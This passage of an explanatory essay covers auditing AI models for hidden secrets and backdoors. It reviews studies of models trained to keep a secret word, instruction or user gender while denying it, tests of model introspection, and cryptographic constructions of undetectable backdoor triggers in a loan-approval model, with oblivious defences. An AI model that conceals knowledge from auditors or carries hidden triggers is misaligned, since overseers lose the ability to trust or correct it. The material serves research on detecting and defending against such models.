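An auditor could choose a test, such as a formula that combines the activations in layer 20 into a score, and ask the owner to prove that the score is above 0.9 on a hundred prompts. The owner could do this with the methods above. But the formula might be detecting something related, such as questions about pregnancy, and would then give the same high score when a man asked on behalf of his partner. The proof would still be valid, but it would only establish the formula's scores on those prompts.

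Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. An owner could prove that the model's hints fit the word "gold" on 95 of 100 prompts, but a model that holds "treasure" might give such hints too. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is even harder to audit, because a proof covers only the chosen inputs, not everything the model might ever do.

### Planting a secret and looking for it

Researchers can study the problem without settling the definition by training a model to keep a secret they already know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* does this with three families of models. The Taboo models each keep a secret word. The Secret Side Constraint models follow an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as one to reply in three sentences, without revealing what it says. The User Gender models learned from 500 examples of advice that all suited a man or all suited a woman. They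 give new users similar advice but deny knowing anyone's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and the results of one technique for uncovering the secret. It was then allowed one guess at the word or the gender, or five guesses at the instruction.

Some of the techniques need no access to the model's internals. They have the model continue a reply that someone else has begun, or write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to withhold the secret may not apply. Others read the activations to see which words are likely outputs partway through the model's computation.

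When the researchers asked the models about their secrets directly, the techniques that had the model continue a text let the auditor find the gender or the instruction over 90% of the time. Guessing would find the gender half the time. All the techniques largely failed on the Taboo models because training had strongly suppressed the English word, but the auditor did noticeably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. Reading the activations helped less than having the model continue a text, since a model that refuses to answer may not need to use its secret at that moment.

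The results also depend on how the researchers planted the secret. In an earlier version of the study, they trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on examples connected with the secrets. This left unusually clear traces in the models' activations, which made the techniques that read them look more effective than they were. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. A secret that a model picked up during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find.

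This kind of audit confirms a secret by learning it. In principle, the owner of a Taboo model could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof. He would commit to the model and the word, then prove that the model gave the word a probability of at least 50% at a specified layer on prompts the auditor had picked. The auditor would learn that some word passed the test, but not which one. She would still need to be convinced that passing means the model holds the word, and that an ordinary model wouldn't pass with any word.

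A failed search is weak evidence unless the auditor knows how good her technique is. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret. If her technique finds 90% of such secrets, a failed search reduces that chance to about 1%. If the technique finds only 10% of them, the chance drops only to about 9%. Tests with planted secrets measure detection rates only for secrets that researchers thought to plant, and the one she is worried about may be quite different.

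### Asking the model about itself

An auditor could also ask the model about its internal state. To test whether its answers are reliable, researchers add a pattern that represents a concept, such as the ocean, to the model's activations and then ask whether it notices an unusual thought.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines the hit rate as how often a model reports something unusual when researchers have planted a concept, and the false-alarm rate as how often it does so when they haven't. The study also counts how often a model both detects a planted concept and names it correctly. Some concepts were much easier to detect than others. Of the 500 tested, 242 had a hit rate of at least 32%.

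*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several of Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4 and 4.1 had particularly high hit rates and no false alarms. Some versions whose training put less weight on honesty and avoiding harm gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, showed no net ability because their false alarms were at least as common as their correct answers.

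*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false alarms in 30 trials with a Qwen model or in 50 with a Llama model. Both samples are small, and a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still produce none in 30 trials about 5% of the time. Both models often detected that something was there but named the wrong concept, with "apple" a common guess.

A model's answer can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. By default, the model denied that any had been planted, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded before the output. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the hit rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and the false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

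If the total false alarm rate were about 0.6%, the model would be about 66 times as likely to answer yes with a planted concept as without one. A no would be much weaker evidence, because the model would answer no 60% of the time with a planted concept and 99% of the time without one. The model's answers also only partly identified the concept. Identifying one of nine concepts takes 3.17 bits of information, and the answers provided 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 without it.

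The researchers knew the model's denials were false because they had planted the concepts themselves. An auditor looking for a state that arose in training has nothing to check the answers against. The experiments also don't show what would happen with a model that has learned to conceal something, such as the User Gender models, which deny knowing a fact they clearly use.

### A trigger that no efficient test can find

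Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases even better tools won't reveal what is hidden in a model, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants.

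The definition compares an honest training program with a dishonest one that produces a model and a key. The trigger is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two programs' models noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two levels of access:

| What the tester can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on any input | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
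| Also read the weights and the training data | Two types of network with one layer of random features | Lattice problems are hard, or, for the second type, finding a hidden pattern in noisy data is hard |

The first result uses a digital signature. With the toy RSA key from earlier, the company could build in a rule that approves any application in which one minor number, raised to the power 5 and divided by 1591, leaves another minor number as the remainder. For example, the rule would approve an application with the numbers 396 and 10. With a key of realistic size, a tester who only runs the model would have to forge a signature to find such an application. Seeing other people's applications that triggered the rule wouldn't help her make a new one. If she could read the weights, though, she might notice the signature check.

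The second result hides the trigger even from someone who reads everything. The model decides by the sign of a sum:

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Here x is the application as a list of numbers. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. A dishonest company chooses each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half, where k is a secret list of numbers. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if the terms were −0.8, +0.6 and −0.5, they would add up to −0.7 and the model would refuse the loan. Adding k would change them to +0.8, −0.6 and +0.5, which add up to +0.7, so the model would approve it.

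Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones without k would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that newer encryption standards rely on. Unlike the signature version, this trigger lets anyone who sees one application before and after the change find k by subtraction and use it on other applications.

The company could cheat by rigging only the random numbers at the start. It could still use the bank's data and the agreed program, and even give a zero-knowledge proof that it had followed every step. The bank therefore has to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the company, as Alice and Bob did in their coin toss. This works if the bank has specified the training method. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case, in which the bank also relies on the company to design the method.

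Further training may not remove a trigger either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any network into one of similar size that gives exactly the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

The strongest of these guarantees doesn't automatically extend to chatbots. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof for testers who can read the weights covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the guarantee to language models using a technique for scrambling programs, which is still far too slow for practical use. Other researchers have moved towards more realistic networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) covers pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)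 covers networks with many layers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who plant a trigger only by adding training examples with false labels. If the finished model responds correctly to new triggers, it must have learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could then run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, and experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, whose attackers rig the random numbers or build the trigger into the network directly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger in use, which an auditor examining a new model is unlikely to have.

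A company could easily show that it had a key by getting the model to approve any application the bank picked, but an honest company would find it harder to show that it doesn't have one.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove triggers without detecting them, and compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

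For example, suppose a program adds numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on 15% of questions. To find 37 + 45, a user picks a random number, say 20. She asks the program for 37 + 20 and gets 57, then 45 − 20 and gets 25, then 57 + 25 and gets 82. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). She repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is very likely to be correct. This works even if someone rigged the program to get 37 + 45 wrong, because she would almost never ask it that question.

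The 2024 paper extends this approach to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain other simple functions such as short decision trees. The proofs assume only things about the model that the user can check herself, such as its average accuracy. They also assume that the task lets her replace her question with random ones whose answers combine into the answer she wants.

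An older defence, which the 2022 paper analyses, runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This removes triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, or can make the model wrong on every input near the target.

A bank might be able to use the newer method if loan risk roughly follows a formula. It is hard to see how the method could work for a chatbot, since nobody knows how to split an open-ended question into random ones and recombine the replies. Even where the method works, the user gets a safe answer without learning whether the model had a trigger.
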